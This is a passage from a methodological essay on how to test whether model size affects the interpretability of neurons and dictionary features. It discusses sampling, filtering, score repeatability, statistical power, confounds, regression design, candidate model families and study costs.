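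Drawing layers first also requires a list of eligible layers, and the 2023 lists differed between models. For most networks, the list included convolutional layers, normalisation layers (which rescale activations) and the outputs of shortcut connections. For GoogLeNet it included only the last layers of each block, and for the vision transformers only the feedforward layers. These differences could have affected the ranking, since Zimmermann and colleagues found in 2024 that convolutional layers score slightly higher than normalisation layers. They probably don't explain GoogLeNet's good result, because GoogLeNet also came first in the 2024 study, which scored every unit outside the first and last layers except those whose activation never changed.

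Testing the most important units can give very different results from testing a random sample. In the study of massive activations, for example, Llama-3.1-8B's original lead over Pythia-1.4B was 0.28, but its lead on randomly chosen features was only 0.05. A fixed number of top features is also a smaller share of a larger dictionary. The top 100 are 4.9% of a dictionary with 2,048 features, but only 0.6% of one with 16,384.

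Colin and colleagues took each model's top three features for each of the same 559 images, so that the features compared would play similar roles. They excluded features active on more than 10% of image patches. Every model got 1,677 trials, but the number of distinct features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B. Averaging over trials counts a feature once for every image it was chosen for, and so describes the features behind a typical decision, while averaging over distinct features counts each feature only once.

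The top three features may also account for different shares of the decision in models of different sizes. If they account for half of a small model's decision and a fifth of a large model's, the large model's score leaves out more of how it classified the image.

### Filters that keep different shares

Studies of dictionary features usually leave out those that never fire in the available text. This can be harmless when few features are excluded. Korznikov and colleagues excluded features that fired less than once per million tokens, and these made up at most 1% of any of their dictionaries.

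The filter matters much more in the study by van der Ben and colleagues. To get about 250 active features from each model, they drew 300 candidates from the dictionary for Pythia-160M and 2,000 from the one for Apertus-8B. They kept roughly 83% of the candidates from the smaller model and 12.5% from the larger. At those rates, about 13,700 of the 16,384 features in Pythia's full dictionary would pass the filter, and about 8,200 of the 65,536 in Apertus's.

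The researchers attribute the low rate in Apertus to sparsity. Both dictionaries use about 160 features per token, so the average feature fires on 0.98% of tokens in Pythia and 0.24% in Apertus. But the average Apertus feature should still fire about 780 times in the text sample, which had 10,000 passages of 32 tokens. Most of the rejected features must therefore be much rarer than average or too weak to pass.

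The threshold could be part of the reason. A feature counted as active if its strongest activation exceeded 0.1 in Pythia or 100 in Apertus, because Pythia's activations are in single digits and Apertus's range from hundreds to thousands. But 0.1 is 2% of an activation of 5, while 100 is 20% of an activation of 500, so the threshold may have been stricter for Apertus, the larger model.

On the main text collection, the tested features averaged 0.655 on detection in Pythia and 0.694 in Apertus. If every rejected feature counted as 0.5, the chance level, the averages would be about 0.63 and 0.52, and Pythia would score higher. Neither comparison isolates size, and some rejected features may have clear meanings that the sample was too small to reveal. Still, the filter affects the result more than the difference between the tested features does.

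The choice of text also determines which features are eligible. Of the 300 Pythia candidates, 258 had at least one active example in the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, but only 215 had one in Wikipedia. Requiring ten examples instead of one would have roughly halved the samples for both models.

Other studies filter features in ways that could hide a change with model size. *ScopeSAE* (2026) samples 100 features from a pool already filtered for activation strength and number of contexts. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) discards features that fire only at their strongest positions, and collects spare candidates so that 100 remain. Because the sample is always full in both cases, the average doesn't show whether filtering removed 5% of one model's candidates and 80% of another's.

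Selecting features by firing rate can determine whether an effect appears. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied a protein structure prediction model and tested whether features that reappear in retrained dictionaries are easier to interpret. An early comparison found no difference, because matching on firing rate had limited both groups to frequently firing features, almost none of which were clear. The effect appeared in a later sample from the 20th to 60th percentiles of firing rate. The paper acknowledges that its researchers chose this band knowing where the effect was likely to be. When models differ in size, the same percentiles could cover features that fire much less often in the larger model.

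### How repeatable are the scores?

A well-chosen sample is of limited use if each unit's score changes whenever someone repeats the test. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores change by varying one part of the procedure at a time. They used four collections of text, five random draws of examples, two explainers and three rewordings of each explanation, and compared three types of sparse autoencoder. In each draw, the explainer saw ten passages chosen at random from the 100 that activated the feature most.

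They scored features by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity measures whether the passages that most activate a feature are the ones that contain the described concept. The next table shows the percentage of variance attributed to each of the five choices, with Pythia first and Apertus second in each cell.

| Score | Text | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Autoencoder type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
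| Simulation | 38, 39 | 50, 47 | 5, 5 | 4, 5 | 2, 3 |
| Detection | 60, 46 | 20, 17 | 11, 9 | 8, 13 | 1, 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48, 29 | 11, 8 | 11, 6 | 29, 57 | 0, 0 |
| Purity | 24, 23 | 63, 62 | 7, 9 | 7, 5 | 0, 1 |

For simulation on Pythia, the paper's text gives the share due to the random choice of examples as 59%, while its detailed results give 50%. Either way, this choice mattered far more than the type of autoencoder, which such scores are often used to compare.

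These percentages add up to about 100 without including differences between features, so they can't show whether the noise is large compared with those differences. For that, the researchers used the intraclass correlation,

ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within a feature).

An ICC of 1 means every feature keeps its score when the procedure changes. When the ICC is near 0, a feature's score in one run barely predicts its score in the next. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 by chance. The researchers call anything under 0.5 poor.

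| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

A low ICC when the text changes may reflect a real difference, because a feature for computer code may be clearer in code than in Wikipedia. But agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, two general collections of web text. Differences between texts can't explain a low ICC when only the draw of examples changes.

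The rankings were just as unstable. Two random sets of ten features out of 250 share 0.4 features on average. When features were ranked by simulation score, the top tens from different draws overlapped by about that much in both models. When they were ranked by detection score, the overlap was no greater than chance in Apertus and about twice chance in Pythia. Anyone who lists a model's "most interpretable features" from a single draw may therefore get a largely different list from another draw.

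The explanations hardly changed between draws. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced nearly the same description, about algebraic equations, and the same detection score of 0.65, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

Some of this instability comes from very short tests. Detection used ten active and ten inactive passages per feature, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. The standard deviation between features within a draw is also about 0.05, so the scores are a weak basis for ranking them. The paper describes simulation as a token-by-token test, but its prompt calls for a single number per text, so each correlation may rest on only a few values.

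Noise in individual features matters less for a model's average, because independent errors largely cancel out. But the simulation averages also varied a lot between draws.

| Average simulation score | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |
| Difference | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.063 | −0.004 | 0.004 |

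Independent noise can't explain swings this large. With a spread of about 0.3 between features, an average over 200 of them should vary by only about 0.02. Something must have raised or lowered the scores of many features together, in both models at once. The researchers suspect the passages used for scoring, but random passages chosen separately for each feature wouldn't move the scores together. A shared setting may be responsible.

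Within any one draw, the models' scores differ by less than 0.07, but Pythia's score from draw 2 and Apertus's from draw 4 differ by 0.65.

### Why 84 units and 30 answers?

Zimmermann and colleagues calculated their sample size before the main experiment. In the pilot, the average scores for GoogLeNet and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 differed by 0.10, and the standard deviation across units was 0.15, which gives an effect size of 0.67. They decided that a gap of ten percentage points between models would be practically relevant, and aimed for a 95% chance of detecting one at a significance level made stricter to allow for up to five tests. This required 86 units per model.

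They then chose to collect 30 answers per unit. If people answer correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of a unit's score is √(p(1 − p)/30), which is 0.073 when p is 0.8 and never more than 0.092, within their target of 0.1. Each participant could answer 40 questions, so 86 units would have needed 64.5 people. They settled on 84 units, which needed 63.

The 95% margin of 4.5 points on the difference between two models comes from the same figures:

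1.96 × 0.15 × √(1/84 + 1/84) = 0.045,

Reducing the margin to two points would take about 430 units per model, and reducing it to one point would take about 1,730. The formula leaves out differences between participants, which add a little uncertainty because each model had its own group.

### More units or more answers?

Testing more units doesn't have to cost more. If B is the variance between units' true scores, W the variance of single answers around them, n the number of units and m the number of answers per unit, the variance of a model's average is

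B/n + W/(nm).

The total number of answers is nm. If that total is fixed, the second term stays the same and the first shrinks as n grows. The next table applies this to the 2023 experiment, assuming an average score of 0.8 and treating the pilot's standard deviation of 0.15 as if it came from 30 answers per unit. Every row uses 2,520 answers per model.

| Units | Answers per unit | Margin on the difference between two models |
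|---|---|---|
| 84 | 30 | 4.5 points |
| 252 | 10 | 3.1 points |
| 840 | 3 | 2.4 points |
| 2,520 | 1 | 2.2 points |

Colin and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a pilot on 80 neurons of DINOv2. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of the data and measured how much the model's score varied. The standard deviation was 0.014 with 30 neurons and all their answers, and 0.028 with all 80 neurons but only one image and three answers each. They therefore spent their main budget on more features instead of more repeats per feature.

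The pilot makes the case look somewhat stronger than it is. The design with 80 neurons and three answers each needs only 240 answers, while the other needed more than 300. The reported error for 60 neurons, 0.006, is also too low for a whole model, because 60 neurons drawn from 80 are bound to resemble the 80. The reported errors imply a standard deviation of about 0.10 between neurons, so a sample of 60 from thousands would have an error of about 0.013.

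Judging individual units still requires several answers per unit, for example to find the clearest units or to relate each unit's score to its firing rate. With one answer, a unit can only score 0 or 1.

Automated scoring makes it practical to test large samples. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) evaluates 1,000 features per autoencoder, and *DLM-Scope* (2026), which studies language models that generate text by diffusion, evaluates up to 1,000. With the same standard deviation of 0.15, the margin of error on the difference between two models would be 1.3 points with 1,000 features per model and 4.2 points with 100.

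### "No difference found" and "no difference"

The 2023 study found no significant difference for most of its 36 pairs of models, but this doesn't show that the models were equally interpretable. A true gap of five points is about twice its standard error of 2.3 points, so after correction for 36 comparisons the study would usually not have detected it.

The interval around a difference is more informative than a significance test. If two models differ by one point in the sample, the interval runs from −3.5 to 5.5. This is good evidence against a ten-point gap in either direction, but it is compatible with no gap or a five-point gap. To conclude that two models are practically equal, a researcher has to choose a margin in advance and show the whole interval lies inside it.

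A ten-point margin may be too wide. The model averages in the 2024 study spanned only about 11 points, so with that margin almost no two of the 835 models would differ meaningfully.

### Units are not evidence about size in general

Testing more units in two models can't show whether size generally affects interpretability, because even perfect measurements would show only how those two models differ. If the town with the large and small schools tested every pupil in both, it would know the exact gap between them, but not whether large schools usually do better, because the two schools also differ in their teachers, buildings and neighbourhoods.

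Models of the same size differ too. If their true averages have a standard deviation of τ, and scores within a model have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n units from one model varies around the norm for its size with variance

τ² + σ²/n.

With τ = 0.03 and σ = 0.15, the standard deviation is 0.034 for 84 units, and testing every unit would reduce it only to 0.030. Even then, two models of equal size would typically differ by about four points, so a four-point gap between a small and a large model would be weak evidence that size affects interpretability.

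The units of one model share its architecture, training data and random starting point, and dictionary features also share one trained dictionary. The 767 units in the 2023 study come from nine models, so they provide only nine data points for a trend with size. A researcher who treated the units as independent would call a correlation as small as 0.07 between size and score significant, but with nine models the correlation must reach about 0.67.

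Even nine overstates the number of independent data points, since four of the models are variants of ResNet-50 and two are versions of ViT-B. The 835 models in the later study provide many more data points, but they also include groups of closely related models, which aren't fully independent evidence.

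## What study design would make a trend with size credible?

A study with many models still needs to specify whether it is estimating the total effect of size or an adjusted effect. When a developer makes a model ten times larger, it usually gains layers, neurons and features, and its units may fire less often. If the average interpretability score rises by 0.06, that rise is the total effect, which includes the effects of all these changes. To estimate an adjusted effect, a researcher might compare only units with the same firing rate and depth, in models with the same number of features per neuron, and measure the difference that remains.

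Someone who wants to know whether larger models will be harder to understand needs the total effect of size. Adjusted effects help explain where that effect comes from.

### How adjustment can erase a real effect

Suppose 0.04 of the 0.06 rise comes from the larger model having narrower units, which fire less often and are easier to describe. Comparing units at equal firing rates would leave only the other 0.02. If the whole rise came from narrower units, the adjusted effect would be zero, even though the larger model would still be easier to understand.

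Adjustment can also reveal effects that cancel each other out. If extra width raises the score by 0.05 and extra layers lower it by 0.05, the total effect is zero, but a comparison at equal depth shows the gain from width.

Matching on a mediator also changes which units the researcher compares. Suppose most units fire on 5% of tokens in a small model and on 0.5% in a large one. Matching at 0.5% would compare the units that fire least often in the small model with typical units in the large one. Those small-model units might be unusual in other ways too, perhaps because they are not fully trained. A study should therefore report the total effect first and treat adjusted effects as possible explanations.

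Flaws in the test distort the answers to both questions. Firing rate can be a mediator and also cause such a flaw. Units that respond to a narrower range of inputs may really be easier to describe, but they also fire less often, which can by itself lower scores such as F1. Adjusting for firing rate would remove both this bias and any real gain in interpretability. It's better to fix the test, for example by using equal numbers of active and silent passages for every unit and choosing silent passages that resemble the active ones.

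### Confounds, mediators and measurement errors

The table sorts the sources of error by their usual role. The last column marks those whose role depends on the question or on how the researcher ran the test.

| Source of error | Usual role | When the role changes |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, training data, tokenizer or training method | Confound | |
| Amount of training text | Confound | Part of the effect if "size" means the whole training budget |
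| Differences between training runs | Confound with one run per size | Averages out over many runs |
| Dictionary width | Confound | Mediator if the larger model needs a wider dictionary |
| Number of units, and features per neuron | Mediator | Part of the answer itself if the question is about counts or coverage |
| Number of layers | Mediator | Confound if the question is about width alone |
| Firing rate | Mediator | Measurement error where it changes the score through the formula |
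| Units that never fire | Mediator | Measurement error if the text sample is too small |
| Massive activations | Measurement error | Mediator if size changes them and they affect how clear the units are |
| Rule for matching layers | Measurement error | |
| Weak explainer, weak scorer or inexpert judges | Measurement error | Part of the effect if the question is what those tools or people can understand |
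| Limits on explanation or passage length | Measurement error | Part of the effect if only short explanations are useful |
| Chance level and clues in the test | Measurement error | |
| High scores in random networks | Measurement error if the question is what training added | Not an error if any predictable unit counts |
| Rules and filters for choosing units | Measurement error | The right rule depends on whether typical or important units matter |
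| Random choice of units and examples | Measurement error | |

### One family, several runs

The main comparison should stay within one model family and use the same tokenizer and the same amount of the same training text, because differences in training can exceed the effect of size. In Colin and colleagues' human study, the image models DINOv2 and ViT-B were the same size, but DINOv2 scored 15 points lower on localizability. That gap is more than twice the one between ViT-S and ViT-B.

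Keeping the recipe the same can require different settings for different model sizes. A learning rate that works well for a small model may work badly for a large one, and the resulting damage could look like an effect of size. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 language models to study how well results from small models predict which training data suit larger ones. They used a published rule to set the learning rate and batch size for each model size.

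Each size also needs several training runs with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and usually the order of the training text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs to the original one at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent across runs of the same size, but two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden jumps in training loss and ended up as outliers.

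If a study used one model of each size, and an unlucky run made the 410-million-parameter model score 0.10 too low, the fitted slope would be too low by 0.057 per tenfold increase in size. If the study used all ten runs and two of them scored 0.10 too low, the error would be only 0.011. Researchers should decide whether to exclude runs with loss jumps before seeing the interpretability scores.

Runs with similar accuracy can learn different things. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, runs of the same size agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The seed can also matter more at some sizes. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models' predictions became more alike across seeds late in training, while smaller models' never did. If interpretability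 scores behave the same way, they will vary more across seeds in small models.

### Width and depth separately

Most model families increase width and depth together, so they can't show which one is responsible for a trend. A study can vary them separately because, at a given size, a model's shape has little effect on its overall performance. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. But *Gemstones*, by McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, found that deeper models reached a lower loss for the same amount of computation, so a study should also record loss.

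The shape also affects what "the effect of size" means. In a standard transformer, the number of parameters outside the embeddings is roughly proportional to depth times width squared. Suppose scores rise by 0.10 for each tenfold increase in width and fall by 0.05 for each tenfold increase in depth. A developer can then make a model ten times larger in several ways:

- Through width alone, which becomes 3.2 times as large, the score rises by 0.05.
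- Through depth alone, which becomes 10 times as large, the score falls by 0.05.
- Through both equally, each becoming 2.15 times as large, the score rises by about 0.017.

A study therefore has to specify how it makes its models larger. Developers usually add both, so the last case is closest to what most people mean by a larger model.

### A measure chosen in advance

Researchers should write down their main measure, sample and analysis before scoring anything, because the choice of measure can change the result. When van der Ben and colleagues compared two types of sparse autoencoder on Pythia-160M, the average scores differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation but by only 0.01 on fuzzing. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing the scores could report either a noticeable difference or none.

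The plan should also specify which models and checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) to include. McLeish and colleagues estimated the exponent that describes how the best number of parameters grows with computing power. With one fitting method, it was 0.46 using all their checkpoints, 0.50 using only those from the first 100 billion tokens, and 0.80 using only those after 120 billion. A trend in interpretability could be just as sensitive to the choice of checkpoints.

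Researchers could divide every model into thirds by relative depth, which works even for a three-layer model, and sample the same number of units from each third. They should record each unit's exact layer and firing rate, and how many candidates each filter removed. To describe the average unit in an image network, they would also need to weight each third by its number of units, because later layers often have more.

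The study should report results for neurons and dictionary features separately, and use dictionaries of several widths for every model. It should test all models on passages from the same text collection and repeat the random draw of examples several times at every size. Otherwise, an unusual draw could shift one model's average and look like an effect of size.

### Controls and explainers at every size

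Every size needs its own network with random weights and its own set of mismatched explanations, because both baselines can change with size.

At every model size, at least two explainers of different strength should explain the same units. None of the explainers should come from the model family under study, so that similarity to the subject model doesn't favour one size. The main analysis should use the same scorer throughout, and a second scorer should score part of the sample to check whether the first hides any differences.

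The study should then repeat the whole comparison in a second model family. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) analysed 485 published models and found that families differ in how their performance changes with size, though often not by much. The same could be true of interpretability. The study should therefore fit a separate slope for each family, because pooling the models could hide a rise in one family and a fall in the other.

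### A regression for the scores

With two explainers, the main analysis could use this regression:

y = α + βS + γE + δSE + bₘ + vᵤ + ε.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y | The score of one unit with one explainer |
| S | The base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters, measured from the middle of the range, so that adding 1 means a tenfold increase |
| E | 0 for the weak explainer and 1 for the strong one |
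| α | The average score of a middle-sized model with the weak explainer |
| β | The change in score for a tenfold increase in size, with the weak explainer |
| γ | How much the strong explainer raises the score of a middle-sized model |
| δ | How much the slope changes when the strong explainer replaces the weak one |
| bₘ | How far model m as a whole lies above or below the trend |
| vᵤ | How far unit u lies above or below its model's average |
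| ε | Remaining noise, such as the luck of the examples |

The terms bₘ and vᵤ are random effects, so the regression estimates how widely they vary instead of treating each as a separate quantity of interest. Without bₘ, 24 models with 1,000 units each would count as 24,000 independent pieces of evidence about size. The regression includes vᵤ because both explainers describe the same units.

In the earlier invented result, scores fell from 0.70 to 0.50 with a weak explainer and from 0.75 to 0.70 with a strong one. If the large model has a hundred times as many parameters as the small one, S runs from −1 to 1, and the regression gives α = 0.60, β = −0.10, γ = 0.125 and δ = 0.075. The slope with the strong explainer is β + δ, or −0.025 per tenfold increase in parameters.

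The regression omits firing rate and number of layers because it estimates the total effect. A second regression can add them to estimate an adjusted effect. The researchers can separate the effects of width and depth by replacing S with the logarithms of both.

Real data may need more terms. One explainer might suit a particular model unusually well, so the explainer's effect should also be allowed to vary between models. If people do the scoring, each person needs a random effect too. The human study in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which compared names for concepts, included random effects for the rater, the concept, the name and the context.

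### How precise would the slope be?

Suppose a study covers eight sizes, evenly spaced in log size over a hundredfold range. Models of the same size vary around the trend with a standard deviation s of 0.03. The 95% margin on the slope is

t × s / √Σ(x − x̄)²,

where x is the base-10 logarithm of each model's size and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of models. The eight sizes are 0.286 apart, so the sum is 3.43 and its square root is 1.85. With one model per size, the standard error is 0.03/1.85 = 0.0162. The multiplier is 2.45, so the margin is 0.040 per tenfold increase either way. Three seeds per size divide the standard error by √3 and lower the multiplier to 2.07, which gives a margin of 0.019.

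The second figure assumes that all 24 runs vary independently around the trend. They may not, because runs of the same size share the same shape and settings. If one size happens to have an awkward number of layers, averaging over more seeds won't remove the effect. The table shows what happens if half the variance is common to all runs of the same size.

| Design | Margin if all runs vary independently | Margin if half the variance is common to a size |
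|---|---|---|
| 8 sizes, 1 seed each | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 8 sizes, 3 seeds each | 0.019 | 0.032 |
| 24 sizes, 1 seed each | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| The 5 PolyPythias sizes, 10 seeds each | 0.017 | 0.061 |

Training one network at each of 24 sizes estimates the trend almost as precisely as training three seeds at each of eight sizes, and it is much safer if networks of the same size tend to depart from the trend in the same way. But with one run per size, researchers can't tell how much of the scatter comes from seeds. A sensible compromise is to train many sizes and repeat a few of them with different seeds. An analysis with several seeds per size should include a random effect for each size.

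If the standard deviation between units is 0.15, testing 100 units per model gives margins of 0.044 and 0.022 for the first two designs. Testing 1,000 units makes the margins almost as small as testing every unit would, so testing more than that helps little.

Subtracting a random network's score makes the slope less precise. If the random networks also vary by 0.03, the margins grow to about 0.056 with one run per size and 0.027 with three. A study can reduce this extra noise by creating more random networks, which takes almost no compute.

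The spread of 0.03 is an assumption. Magnusson and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points in their largest models, but interpretability scores could vary more or less than accuracy. Scoring the ten runs at one PolyPythias size would estimate the spread directly before a larger study begins.

### A scaling study with built-in concepts

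*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* comes closer to this design than most earlier comparisons. The researchers fitted curves to their four interpretability measures for a module of 33,732 named concepts, and used them to predict the results for an 8-billion-parameter model. They kept the data, optimiser and batch size the same across the smaller models. They also studied two kinds of language model, one that predicts the next token and one that fills in masked tokens, which is a form of replication.

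The paper describes the range as three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets it lists for the smaller models with concepts run from 10¹⁹ to about 3.1 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a 31-fold range. The 8-billion-parameter model used 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times the largest of those budgets, so most of the thousandfold range is extrapolation.

The researchers fitted two curves to each measure, one using total compute and the other using the number of parameters and the number of training tokens separately. The table compares both sets of predictions with the results for the large model, which is a masked model.

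| Measure | Better if | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss: errors in detecting the named concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss: overlap between named concepts and other learned ones | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution: share of a prediction that comes from the module | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
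| Concept alignment: match between a concept's name and its tokens, rated 1 to 5 | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

On three of the measures, the large model's results were close to both predictions. On independence loss, it did better than the compute curve predicted but worse than the curve with separate terms predicted. The curve with separate terms had fitted the smaller models better, explaining 94% of the variance rather than 75%, but its prediction was further off. A good fit to small models therefore doesn't guarantee a good prediction for a large one.

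The separate terms are still useful because they show that the measures respond to different factors. Concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with the number of parameters, whereas alignment improved mainly with the amount of training text. In the next-token models, the number of parameters had almost no effect on alignment.

Several features of the design limit what the trends show about size:

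- Width and depth rise together, from 6 layers and a width of 320 to 24 layers and a width of 3,840.
- Every size uses the same peak learning rate, which may suit some sizes better than others.
- The concept library stays the same size, so the module makes up 89% of the smallest model's parameters but only about 4% of the 8-billion-parameter model's.
- Some data points are checkpoints from the same training run, so they aren't independent. The confidence intervals come from resampling the scatter around each curve, which doesn't replace repeated runs.
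- The 8-billion-parameter model had a different mix of data and a different training schedule. Its independence loss rose sharply in the last third of its main training run, which the researchers attribute to the schedule.

The result doesn't transfer to ordinary networks mainly because these models have built-in concepts. Training directly rewards the models for lowering concept loss and independence loss, and also encourages a high concept contribution. Improvement on these measures is therefore partly a case of larger models with more data getting better at what they are trained to do, as they do on most tasks. Alignment is the only one of the four measures that training doesn't directly reward, and it depends mainly on data.

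### Which existing models could serve?

No existing family meets every requirement, but several cover different parts of the design.

| Family | Sizes | Runs | Training text | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Pythia | 10, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters | 1 per size | Same for every size | No repeated runs |
| PolyPythias | 5, from 14 to 410 million | 10 per size | Same collection, order varies | Narrow range |
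| DataDecide | 14, from 4 million to 1 billion | 3 per size, but 2 stop early below 1 billion | 100 tokens per parameter, from each of 25 collections | Training text grows with size |
| Gemstones | 22 shapes, from 50 million to 2 billion | 1 main run per shape | 350 billion tokens each | No repeated runs of the same shape |

The PolyPythias models are the best ones for measuring variation between runs. In most of these runs, both the starting weights and the order of the text differ, but EleutherAI has also released 160-million-parameter versions in which only the starting weights change. A researcher could use these to see which of the two affects interpretability. The family is less suitable for separating the effects of width from those of depth, because the 410-million-parameter model has four times as many layers as the 70-million one and is also twice as wide.

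In the PolyPythias, all sizes except the largest lost some accuracy between about 10,000 and 100,000 training steps, and the smallest lost the most. Comparing only the final checkpoints would therefore confound size with this decline. Scoring interpretability at several checkpoints would show whether a trend with size appears only after the decline.

DataDecide includes more model sizes, but its models with 1 billion parameters are trained on 250 times as much text as those with 4 million. Below 1 billion parameters, the second and third runs stop at 25% of the planned compute, so a comparison with three seeds at every size has to use checkpoints from that point. Its 25 text collections would help check whether a trend depends on the data.

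Gemstones is the best existing model family for separating the effects of width and depth. It covers 11 widths and 18 depths, and at the larger sizes it includes a wide, a deep and a conventionally shaped model. It could also serve as the second family after PolyPythias. LAION's *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* has open models with 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters trained on up to a trillion tokens, but these sizes are too close together to estimate a useful slope.

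Repeated training runs are harder to find for larger models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten 7-billion-parameter models trained with different seeds, but the checkpoints aren't public.

### What would it cost?

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, an approximation that Magnusson and colleagues also use. Eight models ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters would have about 2.06 billion parameters in total, so training each on 100 billion tokens with three seeds would take about 3.7 × 10²¹ operations.

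The main training run for the 8-billion-parameter model with built-in concepts took about 161,000 A100 GPU-hours. At the same efficiency, the 24 smaller models would need roughly 10,000 GPU-hours, or about $20,000 at $2 per hour. Small models usually train less efficiently, so the actual cost would be somewhat higher. The largest size accounts for almost half of the cost. Using a range of 100 million to 10 billion parameters instead would multiply the cost by ten.

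Scoring is cheaper. Testing 1,000 units in each of the 24 trained models and 24 random ones, with three explainers, would produce 144,000 scores. At the rates Paulo and colleagues estimated for Llama 70B, detection would cost about $850 and simulation about $5,200, though repeated draws would multiply both. Training dictionaries of several widths would add to the cost.

Human testing is affordable too. Colin and colleagues paid about 440 participants $2.95 each to test six image models, or about $216 per model. At that rate, paying participants to test 48 networks would cost around $10,400. A researcher who used the existing PolyPythias and Gemstones models would not need to train language models and could spend the money on scoring and dictionaries instead.

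### Which results would count?

The researchers should decide in advance how large an effect would matter. Suppose they choose 0.03 per tenfold increase in network size, or 0.06 over the hundredfold range. The table shows how they could interpret different slopes.

| Estimated slope | 95% interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| −0.055 | −0.074 to −0.036 | Larger models score lower by an amount that matters |
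| −0.020 | −0.039 to −0.001 | Scores fall, but perhaps by too little to matter |
| 0.005 | −0.014 to 0.024 | Any effect is too small to matter |
| −0.020 | −0.060 to 0.020 | The study can't tell |

The last row has the same estimate as the second, but comes from a study with one run per size. Even with the more precise design, the estimate must lie within about 0.011 of zero to show that an effect is too small to matter. With a stricter threshold, such as 0.02, it would have to be almost exactly zero, so a study using that threshold needs more sizes or runs.

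A decline in interpretability with model size is evidence that larger models have less interpretable units only if it appears with the strongest explainer, at matched relative depth and across dictionary widths, and has the same direction in the second model family. If it appears only with the weak explainer, that explainer has more trouble describing the larger models' units, but the units may still have good descriptions.

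If the random networks showed a similar slope, the trend would not be evidence for or against a claim about what models learn, because the test or the dictionary could produce all of it. If interpretability fell steadily with size in one family and stayed flat in the other, that would be evidence about those two families, and the next step would be to find which difference in their training or architecture explains it.
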